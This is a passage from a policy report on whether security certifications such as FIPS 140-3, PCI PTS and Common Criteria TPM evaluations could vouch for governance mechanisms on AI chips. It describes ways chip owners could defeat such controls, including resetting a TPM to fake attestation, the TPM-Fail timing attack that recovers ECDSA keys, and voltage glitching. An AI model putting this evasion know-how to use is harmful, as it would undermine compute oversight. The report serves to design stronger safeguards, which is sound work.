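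Level 3 adds tamper resistance and some tamper response, although a module without covers or doors can meet it with a hard coating alone. Only Level 4 requires a complete tamper-responding envelope. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, a vendor's article, describes a foil that erases sensitive data in response to mechanical, chemical or physical intrusion. The article recommends Level 4 for devices on premises that untrusted people control, which is close to the situation of a governed AI chip. It also claims that such a device "makes physical security irrelevant", which goes well beyond the requirements.

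Even Level 4 would not be enough for a promise about future use, because no FIPS level requires that tampering disable the accelerator as well as erase the keys.

### Separate levels for separate areas

The laboratory assigns a level in each of several areas, such as physical security, key management, operator authentication and self-tests. The overall level is the lowest of these, excluding areas that do not apply.

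NIST lists Apple's Secure Key Store, the part of Apple's chips that protects keys, as "SL2/PHY3", which means Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. A buyer who looked only at the overall level would underestimate how well the hardware resists tampering. In November 2026, the version for Apple's OS 26 was in review and the version for OS 27 was at the laboratory.

High levels in other areas cannot make up for a weak enclosure. IBM's 4758 encryption card received the world's first Level 4 validation in November 1998, under the original FIPS 140-1. IBM (2000) also describes a Model 13, the same basic device with weaker tamper detection, which achieved only Level 3 overall. Cryptsoft's copy of the Model 13's record shows Level 4 in eight areas, including software security and key management, and Level 3 for physical security. The two models would have resisted a remote attacker about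 equally well, but the Model 13 would have been more vulnerable to someone with a drill. For a governance mechanism, the physical level is therefore worth checking before the overall level.

### Testing against fixed requirements

atsec calls the service it sells "conformance testing". ISO/IEC 24759 breaks each requirement into evidence that the vendor must supply and steps that the tester must carry out. Much of the work concerns whether the cryptography is correct. The laboratory feeds known inputs to an encryption function, compares the results with the right answers, and checks that the module runs similar tests on itself. Testers also attack the hardware to some extent, for example by trying to peel off a seal without leaving a mark.

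At the higher AVA_VAN levels of Common Criteria, evaluators look for attacks the vendor did not foresee and score their difficulty in terms of attack potential. FIPS 140-3 has no equivalent score. Suppose two modules each have a mesh that erases the keys when someone drills through it, and a skilled attacker would need two days to find a way past one mesh and two years for the other. If both meshes meet the written requirements, both modules can pass at Level 4, and their certificates will look the same.

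One advantage of the fixed list is that Level 3 imposes the same requirements on every vendor, while a Common Criteria certificate can combine a high grade with a very narrow claim. FIPS 140-3 could therefore serve as a minimum standard for the part of an AI chip that stores keys, supplemented by open-ended attack testing.

Side-channel attacks recover secrets from timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. An owner can measure a chip's power use for months without opening it, so an enclosure that detects drilling may not help. FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, left defences against these attacks to an optional area called "mitigation of other attacks". The sec-certs page *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* records that IBM's 4769 card reached Level 4 overall with that area marked "N/A". The card may well have such defences, but its Level 4 rating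 doesn't show that it does.

FIPS 140-3 gives non-invasive attacks an area of their own, but vendors have commonly marked it as not applicable, and NIST had approved no metrics for such tests when it introduced the standard. A comparison of FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 by Encryption Consulting, a firm that advises companies on encryption, describes resistance to these attacks as a testable requirement at the higher levels, which overstates how much testing has happened in practice. Unless a module's security policy states a level for non-invasive security, it is safest to assume that the laboratory did not test for side channels.

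### Level 4 and the end of FIPS 140-2

Very few products have reached Level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. They noted that neither company had published much about its tamper protection. They also noted that nobody had publicly broken the devices, but that it was unclear how well they would resist a state-backed attacker.

The count depends on what qualifies as a device. IBM's 4769 card has at least two Level 4 certificates for different firmware, while the ENFORCER R1 certificate covers four hardware versions. More importantly, these certificates were issued under FIPS 140-2, which has now ended. NIST stopped accepting new FIPS 140-2 products several years ago and said it would move all remaining certificates to a "Historical List" after 21 September 2026.

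| Device | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| IBM 4769 | Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, with a sunset date of 21 September 2026 |
| Private Machines ENFORCER, first generation | Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, subject to the same deadline |
| IBM 4770, two firmware versions | In review under FIPS 140-3 |
| Private Machines ENFORCER R2 | Entered the FIPS 140-3 queue in September 2025, no longer on the public list |
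| Utimaco CSe | Seeking Level 4 under FIPS 140-3, with the laboratory answering reviewers' comments |

Very few devices, and possibly none, therefore probably have an active Level 4 certificate. The count depends largely on whether the ENFORCER R2 has passed. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows it waiting for review on 7 September 2025, and since then it may have passed, been withdrawn or had its name hidden from the list. NIST's list gives no level for the IBM 4770, but IBM presumably wants Level 4 because the 4770 succeeds a Level 4 card.

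Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, explains that modules on the Historical List keep running but that federal agencies "should not include" them in new procurements. Anyone who writes a certificate requirement into an AI agreement has to plan for this. If a treaty had required governance hardware with an active Level 4 certificate, a change of standard could have left its members with no hardware they were allowed to install, even though nobody had found a flaw in it.

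The existing Level 4 devices also differ from a guarantee processor in ways that would complicate certification. An IBM security policy for the 4769, reproduced by sec-certs, describes fixed configurations and does not allow firmware updates, but a flexHEG needs rules that authorised parties can change. Its designers could perhaps keep the certified firmware fixed and load the rules as signed data. A laboratory would then have to decide how much the data could alter the module's behaviour.

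The ENFORCER is a closer precedent because it protects a general-purpose computer, not just a key store. *Private Machines*, a description by the vendor's business partner HashiCorp, calls it the first cloud-ready server to achieve Level 4 under FIPS 140-2. The ENFORCER shows that a vendor can put a working server inside a tamper-responding enclosure and get it certified. But its hardware version numbers appear to match small server boards with low-power processors. An enclosure for an AI accelerator would have to let out far more heat without leaving a path for a probe.

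### What the H100 certificate covers

The sec-certs *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists NVIDIA's H100 as under test at a laboratory from 22 February 2024, and NVIDIA had released newer generations by the time the CMVP issued the certificate.

The module's name, "H100 Tensor Core GPU", doesn't show whether its boundary encloses the whole processor or only its security functions. A regulator would need to check this in the security policy, which has to define the boundary. The policy's list of services is also important, because if it doesn't include signing attestation reports, the certificate provides little information about the function that matters most for governance.

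An overall Level 2 rating is no evidence that the chip resists sophisticated physical tampering. Level 2 requires the package to show traces of tampering, but it does not require sensors, a hard enclosure or automatic erasure of keys. NVIDIA may have obtained a higher level for physical security alone, as Apple seeks to do, but the overall level would not reflect that.

The chip may be more secure than its certificate shows. NVIDIA lists encrypted firmware, fault-injection countermeasures and an on-chip root of trust among the chip's security features. But fault-injection countermeasures are mandatory only at Level 4, so a Level 2 pass does not show that anyone outside NVIDIA tried to defeat them. A regulator concerned about the voltage attack on the firmware check would have to request that test separately.

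Before relying on the certificate, an export-control agency would also have to compare the certified hardware and firmware versions with those the chip reports. Neither the certificate nor this check would show whether the chip's location replies or workload records were accurate.

### Newer chips and Caliptra

No NVIDIA accelerator newer than the H100 appears on NIST's two lists from the end of November 2026. A newer one may still be undergoing validation or have completed it, because the lists omit the names of 10 of their 407 entries and products leave the lists after validation.

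NVIDIA has submitted at least one newer component, the "NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module", which entered review on 16 September 2026 according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Vera is NVIDIA's general-purpose processor for data centres, and the module's name suggests a security controller inside it. By the end of November, the module was missing from the displayed list. If it has passed, the certificate would cover part of a processor that works alongside AI accelerators, not the accelerators themselves.

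Caliptra might make it easier to certify many different chips. It is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, accelerators and storage devices. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. Thales' *Strengthening the Fundamental Security Pillars for Caliptra*, a vendor brief from July 2026, describes the design as a small processor core with its own firmware and dedicated circuits for cryptography.

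Caliptra's designers had FIPS 140-3 in mind. Caliptra supports the self-tests a module must run at startup, and its rules require chip makers to generate device secrets from a random source that meets NIST's standard. Thales also describes a cloud provider seeking Level 3 for encrypted links between chips, with each chip's identity rooted in Caliptra. These features prepare a product for validation, but Thales reports no certificate for Caliptra. Neither NIST list names a Caliptra module, though a chip maker could have submitted one under another name.

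A certificate for one chip containing Caliptra would not automatically cover another. Two manufacturers can use the same code but produce chips with different packaging, power circuits and resistance to probing. The manufacturers could share much of the documentation and many of the cryptographic tests, but a laboratory would have to examine each chip's physical protection.

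## What payment terminals and bank cards show about certification at scale

Card terminals in ordinary shops erase their keys as soon as someone breaks into them, which few FIPS 140 products do. A merchant can handle a terminal freely and may be dishonest, so its designers cannot trust whoever holds it. The payment industry has certified such terminals for about two decades. Its record shows how well certification works for cheap devices within easy reach of attackers, and how much of the system's security comes from outside the device.

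### A scheme run by the card networks

The PCI Security Standards Council is a company formed by the card networks. In 2020 its members were American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa. Its PIN Transaction Security programme (PCI PTS) mainly approves payment terminals, which read customers' cards and PINs, and hardware security modules (HSMs), which are protected computers that banks use to process PINs and manage keys.

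The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Transaction Security Device Testing and Approval Program Guide, v1.9* (2020) describes the usual arrangement of vendor, laboratory and authority, with the Council as the authority. The Council has 14 days to raise questions about a laboratory's report. It also keeps two samples of each newly approved terminal to try new attacks on later or to use in investigating a compromise. Vendors must report a breach within 24 hours of discovering it.

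Reference samples would be useful for AI chips too. An inspector who suspects that an owner has altered a chip needs an unaltered chip of the same revision to compare it with. A rival government may not trust a sample that the chip's maker supplies years later.

The Council leaves enforcement to the card networks. Some networks require approved terminals, according to the Council's *Approved PTS Devices* page. They can do this without a new law because a merchant reaches the network through a contract with a bank, which in turn has a contract with the network. A merchant who ignores the rules risks losing the ability to take cards.

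A "restricted" approval for a hardware security module (HSM) is valid only if the HSM stays in a controlled environment, while an "unrestricted" one is valid anywhere. An AI chip would need the equivalent of an unrestricted approval, since the suspected attacker controls the building that houses it.

Bank cards go through a separate process at EMVCo, which the major card networks jointly own. EMVCo evaluates the chip, the chip with its operating system, and the finished card. Each evaluation can reuse earlier results, much as in a composite evaluation under Common Criteria. The laboratories score attacks in much the same way as for other smart cards. Each network then decides which cards banks may issue under its brand.

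EMVCo also tests terminals, but mostly to check that they work with cards. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008), a study of two approved terminals, notes that EMVCo's "Level 1" approval only ensures compatibility. A buyer therefore can't conclude from EMV approval that a terminal resists tampering.

### How a terminal protects its keys

A terminal holds secret keys that encrypt the customer's PIN on its way to the bank. In a typical design, the keys are in memory that loses its contents without power, and a small battery preserves them when the terminal is unplugged. The Ingenico i3300, one of the terminals in the 2008 study, shows how the rest of the protection works:

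1. A switch detects when someone opens the case, and four contacts detect when someone lifts the keypad panel.
2. A mesh that fills one layer of the circuit board detects drilling from behind.
3. Hard resin encloses the processing module, with a coarser mesh around it.
4. When a sensor trips, a monitoring circuit erases the keys.

A circuit can erase keys by cutting the power to the memory or by overwriting it. Overwriting is more reliable because, according to Drimer and colleagues, extreme temperatures or voltages can preserve data for seconds or minutes after the power is cut.

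The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements, v6.1* (2022) requires a terminal under attack to erase its sensitive data and become "immediately inoperable". As written, this goes further than any level of FIPS 140-3. But a terminal can meet the requirement much more easily than an AI chip can, because a terminal whose keys have been erased cannot communicate securely with the bank.

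A payment terminal can still be useful to a criminal after its keys are gone. In 2006 Drimer and Murdoch replaced the insides of one and made it play Tetris. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Chip, Pin and Tetris* (2006) quotes their warning that someone could present such a terminal to customers as genuine and collect their card details and PINs. An AI accelerator without its keys would be even more useful, because it could still compute.

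Unique keys limit the damage when an attacker defeats these protections. In a scheme called DUKPT (derived unique key per transaction), the bank or its processor keeps a base key in an HSM and combines it with each terminal's identifier to produce a unique initial key for that terminal. The terminal derives a new key for each payment and erases the old one. The HSM can recalculate the payment's key when the payment arrives. An attacker who opens one terminal therefore cannot use its keys to decrypt PINs from other terminals, or past PINs from the same one. However, anyone who steals the base key can calculate the keys of every terminal that depends on it. A chip maker would need similar protection for the signing keys it uses to vouch for its chips' identities.

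The latest terminal requirements, version 7.0, allow an exception to key erasure that may suit AI chips. According to the Council's announcement, *Just Published* (Malone, 2025), a key may survive tampering if past data stays safe and extracting the key requires "the destruction of the processing element using the key". A chip with such a key might not need a battery. The owner of a smuggled chip would gain little by extracting its key to defeat location checks, because the owner could use the key to answer from a permitted country but the chip would no longer work. This holds only if extraction destroys the accelerator. If it destroys only a small security processor that the owner can bypass, the owner has both the key and a working accelerator.

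### How hard an attack must be

PCI PTS gives attacks points for finding and repeating them, as the smart-card method does, but it sets a separate minimum for each kind of attack. Version 6.1 of the terminal requirements, from March 2022, included these:

| What the attacker does | Minimum total | Minimum for repeating the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into the terminal and extracts keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
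| Bugs the keypad to record PINs | 26 | 13 |
| Works out PINs from sound, power use or emissions | 26 | 13 |
| Alters or bugs the chip-card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Changes the display so that customers enter PINs at the wrong time | 18 | 9 |
| Taps the magnetic-stripe or contactless reader | 16 | 8 |

New terminals must now meet version 7.0, which made 59 changes to the requirements, so vendors should check the current figures. Terminals approved under version 6 will remain in use for years.

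The two scales use different point tables, so the 35 points for a terminal's keys can't be compared directly with the 31 that a smart card needs for AVA_VAN.5. More importantly, the terminal requirements set a separate minimum for repeating an attack, shown in the second column of figures. A smart card could reach AVA_VAN.5 even if its easiest attack scored 32 points for finding and none for repeating, whereas a terminal with an attack that scored none for repeating would fail every requirement in the table. An owner with 10,000 AI chips can spread the effort of finding an attack over all of them, so a certificate for those chips should also set a minimum score for repeating it.

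Separate minimums also let the scheme's designers decide what deserves the most protection. An AI chip scheme could set one minimum for extracting the signing key and another for falsifying the count of operations. But if the second were much lower, owners would attack the counter instead of the key.

### How approvals expire

PCI PTS approvals expire according to the version of the requirements that the device met. The Council's 2020 guide sets the expiry date at six years after the next version takes effect. In practice, the Council has often allowed more time:

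| Terminal requirements | Published | Expiry date in the 2020 guide | Actual or current expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | April 2010 | April 2021 | April 2021 |
| Version 4 | June 2013 | April 2023 | April 2024 |
| Version 5 | September 2016 | April 2026 | April 2027 |
| Version 6 | June 2020 | April 2030 | April 2032 |

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025) attributes the extra year for version 5 to a shortage of technicians, limited hardware supply and complicated upgrades. The Council acknowledges that older terminals may be less resistant to some new attacks but does not expect a material increase in risk. Version 6 has had two extensions. The second, in the Council's *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2025), also allowed new approvals under version 6 until 30 June 2026. The Council's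 *Extension of PCI PTS HSM v4 Security Requirements and Device Approval Expiration* (2026) similarly postponed the dates for two versions of the HSM requirements.

The PCI Security Standards Council moves an expired device to a separate list, and each card network decides whether merchants may still buy or use it. When approvals for version 2 HSMs ended in April 2022, the Council's notice on the *expiration of the approval of PCI PTS HSM version 2 devices* (2022) warned that the devices might not withstand the latest attacks and advised owners to replace them as soon as feasible. Yet one of the Council's tables gives April 2028 as the end of life for those HSMs in its listed encryption services. *PCI Compliance for Legacy Devices*, a guide by the consultancy Tevora, quotes a similar rule that lets such services pass reassessment with terminals up to five years past expiry.

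Since version 6, firmware approvals have been shorter, lasting about three years, after which a laboratory has to recheck the firmware against a limited set of requirements. An AI chip scheme could likewise give a long approval to hardware that nobody can change and a short one to the software that runs on it.

### The 2008 terminal study

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson of the University of Cambridge examined the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, two of the most widely deployed terminals in Britain, which they bought online for less than $20 each. Both had passed Visa's evaluation, which predated the Council's scheme. Banks also described the Ingenico terminal as "Common Criteria Evaluated".

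To pass under Visa's rules, a vendor had to show that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that inserting a bug to steal PINs would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours, or be detected. Drimer and colleagues found that neither terminal met any of these four conditions. A paperclip, a needle and some wire were enough to record the data passing between the card and the terminal. With the owner's consent, they repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the alarm.

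The mesh and switches mostly worked as intended, and both terminals protected the bank's keys fairly well. But the line to the customer's card lay partly outside the protected area and carried the PIN unencrypted. A criminal could copy the card details onto a magnetic stripe and withdraw cash with the stolen PIN. An insider told the researchers that the parts of a closely related product had met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told the designers how their parts fitted into the overall security. The core specifications for chip payments ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 on testing, but included no single document that explained the system's security.

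An AI chip could fail in the same way if its signing key were well protected but the path from its operation counter were not. The study proposes a short security architecture document that follows each piece of sensitive data across every boundary. For an AI chip, the document would trace a usage record from the circuit that counts operations to the agency that reads the total.

In November 2007, the researchers sent a draft to the certifiers and vendors and asked whether they would withdraw the terminals' approval and discipline the laboratories.

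| Organisation | Response |
|---|---|
| Visa | None |
| Ingenico | Did not answer the questions |
| Verifone, which had acquired the Dione line | Referred the researchers to the other organisations |
| APACS, the British banks' trade association | Denied that the evaluations were defective, refused to withdraw the terminals or name the laboratories, and said that criminals had easier methods |
| GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria in Britain | Said that the Ingenico terminal had been "evaluated" but never "certified", so it was outside GCHQ's oversight |

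GCHQ's answer showed that anyone could hire a laboratory to apply Common Criteria methods and then advertise the product as "evaluated", without any government body reviewing the work. GCHQ would object only to a false claim of certification. A regulator should therefore check whether an AI chip is on the certification authority's own list and not rely on the vendor's announcement.

### What has changed since 2008

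Later versions of the PCI requirements address several of these weaknesses. Dark Reading's *Version 4.0 of the PTS POI requirements focus on increasing robustness* reports that version 4 made additional source code reviews mandatory. Version 5 strengthened protection against side-channel attacks and required terminals to accept firmware updates, according to *PTS POI Security Requirement Change Analysis*. Version 6 separated attacks that penetrate the device to reach its keys from those that only monitor it.

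Version 6.1 also covers the route that the Cambridge researchers used. An unencrypted PIN may travel to the card reader only through a protected environment, and the slot must not have room for both a card and a foreign object. The minimum score for attacking an ordinary chip-card reader is still lower than for the keypad (20 compared with 26), although an attacker may be able to steal a PIN at either.

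Stricter wording alone would not have prevented the 2008 failure, because the terminals didn't meet the rules that already existed. The Council's review of each laboratory report and the samples it keeps are more direct remedies. But vendors still choose and pay their laboratories, which Drimer and colleagues considered a root of the problem. They proposed that the certification body reward outsiders who find flaws in evaluated products, paying $10,000 per flaw at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4, so that it would lose money whenever it tolerated a careless laboratory. These amounts would probably be too low for AI chips, since a working attack could be worth far more to a smuggler.

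### Who pays when the protection fails

Card networks can also enforce security by deciding who pays for fraud. In October 2015 the main networks in the United States began to hold merchants responsible for certain counterfeit-card losses if their terminals could not read chips. Merchants could keep their old terminals if they accepted this risk. The networks didn't have to inspect every shop, because they could tell from a disputed payment which kind of terminal had handled it.

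Liability works badly when it falls on people who cannot improve security. In Britain in 2008, banks approved the terminals and merchants bought them, but cardholders often paid for the fraud. Drimer and colleagues report that European banks routinely accused customers of negligence or even complicity, while US customers had better legal protection. British banks had saved perhaps $1 per card, across 70 million accounts, by issuing cards that couldn't encrypt the PIN. Some of the resulting losses fell on others, so the banks had less reason to pay for better cards.

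Certification can make this worse. One of the researchers had seen the banks' expert witnesses rely on a terminal's certification in court. If a certificate protects its holder from blame, the holder will want it whether or not the product is secure. Any liability rule for AI chips should therefore keep the chip maker responsible for flaws in a certified mechanism. The maker would then have a reason to choose a demanding laboratory.

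### Which of these conditions hold for AI chips

The payment industry accepts that some attacks will succeed. In its version 6.1 requirements, the Council states that the aim is to make fraud less likely and limit its consequences, not to eliminate it. This works because losses are mostly small and banks can treat them as a cost of business. Export controls may also work despite some failures. If a country wants to slow a rival's AI industry and 1 per cent of 200,000 chips escape control, the policy still mostly succeeds. But those 2,000 chips could be enough for a secret training run that an international agreement prohibits.

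Banks also have independent evidence of fraud. They can look for unusual payments, and customers complain when money disappears from their accounts. APACS argued that such measures had caught terminal fraud quickly, though Drimer and colleagues knew of two criminal cases in which the defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. When an AI chip signs a false report, no customer loses money and complains. A monitoring service could notice that two devices were using the same key or that a chip had stopped reporting, but it would need inspections or other outside evidence to catch a false report that looked normal.

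Liability could influence a cloud company that has assets to lose and wants to buy more chips. NVIDIA's decision to require its monitoring software at neoclouds outside the United States shows that a supplier can impose conditions after the sale, at least on customers who still need it. The threat of liability is weaker against a shell company that plans to disappear, and weakest against a government that considers the chips vital to its security. A deposit that the buyer forfeits if chips go missing would help deter the shell company, but probably not the government.

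The high price of AI chips is another problem. A merchant can replace a terminal cheaply after a false alarm or a rule change, yet the Council has still had to postpone expiry dates. Ten thousand accelerators at $30,000 each cost $300 million, so their owners would press much harder for an extension. The price also makes attacks more worthwhile. If defeating the controls on a $30,000 chip cost $25,000, the old Visa threshold, a buyer who could not legally buy unrestricted chips might pay it.

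The card networks' greatest advantage is that an honest merchant can't earn anything from a terminal unless the networks accept its transactions. An accelerator can train a model without anyone else's approval. A renewable operating licence would recreate some of that dependence, because the provider could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had failed an inspection or whose certificate had expired. Without such a licence, the owner of an accelerator with an expired certificate can keep using it or sell it to a buyer who doesn't care about certification.

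## What the Trusted Platform Module shows about certified security features in computers

Almost every new PC and server contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip or firmware function that stores cryptographic keys, records which software the machine started with, and signs statements about that record. Of the certified devices, it is the most similar to an AI chip governance mechanism. Both use a signing key kept inside the hardware to report to a distant party who can't see or control the machine. But a computer still works without its TPM, unlike a payment terminal, which is useless to a merchant once it loses its keys.

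### How a TPM reports on a computer

A TPM builds up its record as the computer starts:

1. The first code to run, which is part of the computer's boot firmware, calculates a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the next program and sends it to the TPM.
2. The TPM combines this hash with the value already in one of its registers: new value = H(old value ‖ program's hash), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".
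3. The next program starts and does the same for the one after it.
4. Later, a remote party sends a random number. The TPM signs it together with the register values, and the remote party compares those values with the ones that approved software would produce.

A program cannot delete its own entry, because every later value depends on it and the register returns to its starting value only when the TPM resets.

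The TPM does not observe the computer's software directly. The Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), from the industry consortium that writes the TPM specification, calls it a "passive device" controlled by that software. The evaluation does not cover the boot firmware that takes the first measurement. An owner can fake a report by short-circuiting pins on the connection between the TPM and the processor, which resets the TPM's registers while the computer keeps running. The owner then sends the TPM the hashes of approved software, and the TPM signs a false report even though its key remains secure. An AI chip that reported to a separate security chip would need protection against the same attack.

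Many computers also have secure boot, which refuses to start software without a valid signature. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that secure boot needs no secret on the device, only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Attestation needs a private key, and anyone who extracts it can forge reports. A renewable operating licence for an AI chip is more like secure boot, since the chip only has to check the provider's signature. Reading the public key would not help an owner evade the licence; they would have to replace the key or bypass the check. A chip's usage records and its replies to location checks depend on a private key, so they need stronger protection against key extraction.

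### How a TPM is certified

The Trusted Computing Group's specification defines the commands a TPM must support, and the group's protection profile sets the security requirements. The current profile requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.4, plus stricter rules for securing the development site and fixing flaws. A certified TPM must therefore resist attackers with moderate attack potential, one step below the requirement that Infineon's smart-card chip met.

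The TPM profile accounts for a hostile owner. One of the 16 threats it lists is physical attack by someone who "may be a hostile user". Its only assumption about the TPM's surroundings is that someone installs and configures the TPM according to the manual. Vendors must conform strictly to the profile, so they can't leave the hostile user out of their own security targets. An AI chip profile could take the same approach.

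The Trusted Computing Group also keeps its own list of certified products, which had 85 TPM entries in late 2026. To be listed, a product needs a Common Criteria certificate and must pass functional tests, which the vendor runs itself using the group's software. The group checks that the results show a pass but does not confirm that the vendor ran the tests properly on the actual product. It can also list a product as "In Progress" before the Common Criteria certificate arrives. A listing therefore adds little independent evidence of security beyond the certificate.

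A current example is STMicroelectronics' ST33TPHF2XSPI, which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI certified on 17 July 2026 for five years. ANSSI's *Rapport de certification / Certification report EUCC-3090-2026-68* (2026) gives the level as EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, which is higher than the profile requires. The laboratory, run by Thales and the French space agency, scored attacks on the smart-card scale. It found that some of the chip's cryptography departed from French and European guidelines, but found no weakness that an attacker at the tested level could exploit. Other members of the international recognition agreement accept the certificate only up to EAL2 with basic flaw-fixing procedures.

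ENISA's *ST33TPHF2XSPI & ST33TPHF2XI2C* (2026), the official public database entry for this chip's certificate, shows AVA_VAN level 4 in one field and AVA_VAN.5 in another. A regulator that filtered the database by the first field would underestimate the chip, and an entry that overstated a chip's level would be more dangerous.

US government buyers also want FIPS validation, which is a separate process. On 24 November 2026, four months after ANSSI certified the same model, NIST listed it as waiting for the laboratory to answer reviewers' comments. STMicroelectronics already had FIPS 140-3 certificates for some newer TPMs, and had announced them in September 2024 as the industry's first.

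The protection profile allows the computer maker or the user to install new firmware, even an uncertified version, on a certified TPM. It requires only that the user know which version is installed and whether it is certified. That is enough for owners who want to protect their own data, but the regulator of an AI chip would need the same information in a form that the owner could not alter.

### Discrete, integrated and firmware TPMs

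Computer makers can provide the same TPM commands in several ways:

| Type | Where it runs | Main exposure | Common Criteria certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A separate chip on the circuit board | The wires between it and the processor | Usual |
| Integrated | Dedicated circuits inside a larger chip | Power supply and other parts it shares with that chip | Less common |
| Firmware | A program on a protected processor or in a protected mode of the main one | Flaws in that processor and its other software | Rare |
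| Virtual | Software on a cloud provider's server | Whoever controls the server | Rare |

The categories overlap. Intel's Platform Trust Technology is a firmware TPM, but it runs on a small separate processor in Intel's chipsets.

Firmware TPMs cost little because they need no extra chip, and they have no exposed wires to attack. But they are harder to certify because a laboratory would have to examine the processor they run on, which the manufacturer designed mainly for other work and replaces every generation or so. Certification has therefore been most common for discrete TPMs, even though an owner can interfere with their connection to the processor.

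An AI chip designer could avoid that weakness by building the mechanism into the accelerator, where it could monitor the computation directly, but the certificate would then have to cover much more of the accelerator.

### TPM-Fail

In 2019 a certified TPM failed against an attack that its protection profile specifically covered. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) measured how long TPMs from four manufacturers took to create digital signatures. They recovered private keys from two of them, a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics and Intel's firmware TPM. The chips from Infineon and Nuvoton showed some variation in timing, but not enough to recover a key.

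The attack works on ECDSA, a common signature method. For each signature, the TPM picks a fresh random number k and calculates

s = k⁻¹(H(m) + d·r) mod n

where m is the message, d is the private key, r is a number derived from k, and n is a public constant. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns a single k can solve the equation for d.

The vulnerable TPMs leaked part of k, the secret random number used in each signature, because they signed faster when k began with zeros. On the STMicroelectronics chip, each extra leading zero saved about the same amount of time. The researchers collected 40,000 signatures and kept the 35 fastest, assuming that k began with at least eight zeros in each. Eight known bits from each of 35 signatures add up to 280 bits, slightly more than the 256 bits of the private key. Lattice reduction, a standard mathematical technique, then recovered the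 key within seconds or minutes.

| Device | Attacker's access | Signatures needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics chip | Administrator | About 40,000 | 80 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Administrator | 1,248 | Under 4 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Ordinary user | About 15,000 | 18 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Remote user of a virtual private network | About 44,000 | 5 hours |

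The administrator results are the most relevant to an AI chip's owner. None of the attacks required opening a chip, so a tamper-responding enclosure would not have prevented them.

The STMicroelectronics chip had both a FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificate and a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. FIPS 140-2 left defences against side-channel attacks optional, so the FIPS certificate gave little assurance against timing attacks. The vulnerability is harder to excuse under Common Criteria, because the TPM protection profile required resistance to timing attacks. One Common Criteria certificate, from ANSSI (2018), covered two firmware versions that the vendor later listed as vulnerable, with vulnerability analysis at level AVA_VAN.4.

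On the smart-card scale that ENISA now uses, TPM-Fail scores well short of the 25 points needed for that level. Finding the attack would score about 12 points, even if it took an expert more than four months with standard equipment. Repeating it in under a day with the published tools would add about 7. The total of roughly 19 is enough only for AVA_VAN.2. Other evaluators might score the attack a little differently, but probably not by enough to justify the certificate. The laboratory either missed the timing difference or failed to recognise that it revealed the key.

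The researchers reported the flaw to Intel on 1 February 2019, and within two weeks Intel traced it to an outdated version of its cryptographic library. Intel released a fix more than nine months after the report, on 12 November. STMicroelectronics learned of its flaw on 15 May and gave the researchers a corrected TPM. On 12 September, they confirmed that it was resistant to the attack. STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation* adds that the updated firmware passed a new evaluation with the laboratory and the French certification body.

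The corrected firmware received a new certificate at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.4, the same level as the vulnerable firmware, according to sec-certs. A buyer who compared only the grades would have had no reason to prefer the corrected version. After the security researcher Thomas Roche described a different flaw, EUCLEAK, in Infineon's software, BSI also issued new certificates for three updated TPMs.

Computer makers had to distribute STMicroelectronics' update to their customers. In *Information on ST's TPM firmware update*, the company told users they could skip the update if they did not use the affected function or if the computer had other protection. It warned in a later technical note, *ST33TPHF2ESPI, ST33TPHF20SPI, ST33TPHF2EI2C and ST33TPHF20I2C TPM 2.0 security recommendations* (2020), that a chip removed from its computer remains vulnerable until someone updates its firmware.

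This way of fixing flaws depends on the owner wanting the fix. The owner of a governed AI chip might prefer to keep the vulnerable version, so the relying party would have to reject reports from old firmware. Even that would not be enough if the owner had already extracted the key. Under the current TPM profile, a firmware update preserves the device's stored keys and its seeds (the secret values it derives keys from). The owner could install the update, keep a copy of the old key, and use it to sign reports that appear to come from the new version. After a flaw like TPM-Fail, an AI chip scheme would have to replace the signing keys as well as the firmware, and would need a way to tell which chips had not been compromised.

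Moghimi and colleagues concluded that Common Criteria needed a continuously evolving evaluation process. They noted that certified TPMs had failed in this way once before, with ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's chips generated keys. More frequent testing would have helped only if the laboratory had looked for this leak, which the researchers found without access to the design.

### Later weaknesses in firmware TPMs

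In 2023 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin attacked AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the voltage of the security coprocessor it runs on. With two to three hours of physical access, they could extract the TPM's entire contents, including the computer's disk encryption keys. A laboratory evaluating a TPM against the consortium's profile would have to consider this kind of attack, but most firmware TPMs never undergo this evaluation. Petrie and Aarne worry about similar voltage attacks on AI chips.

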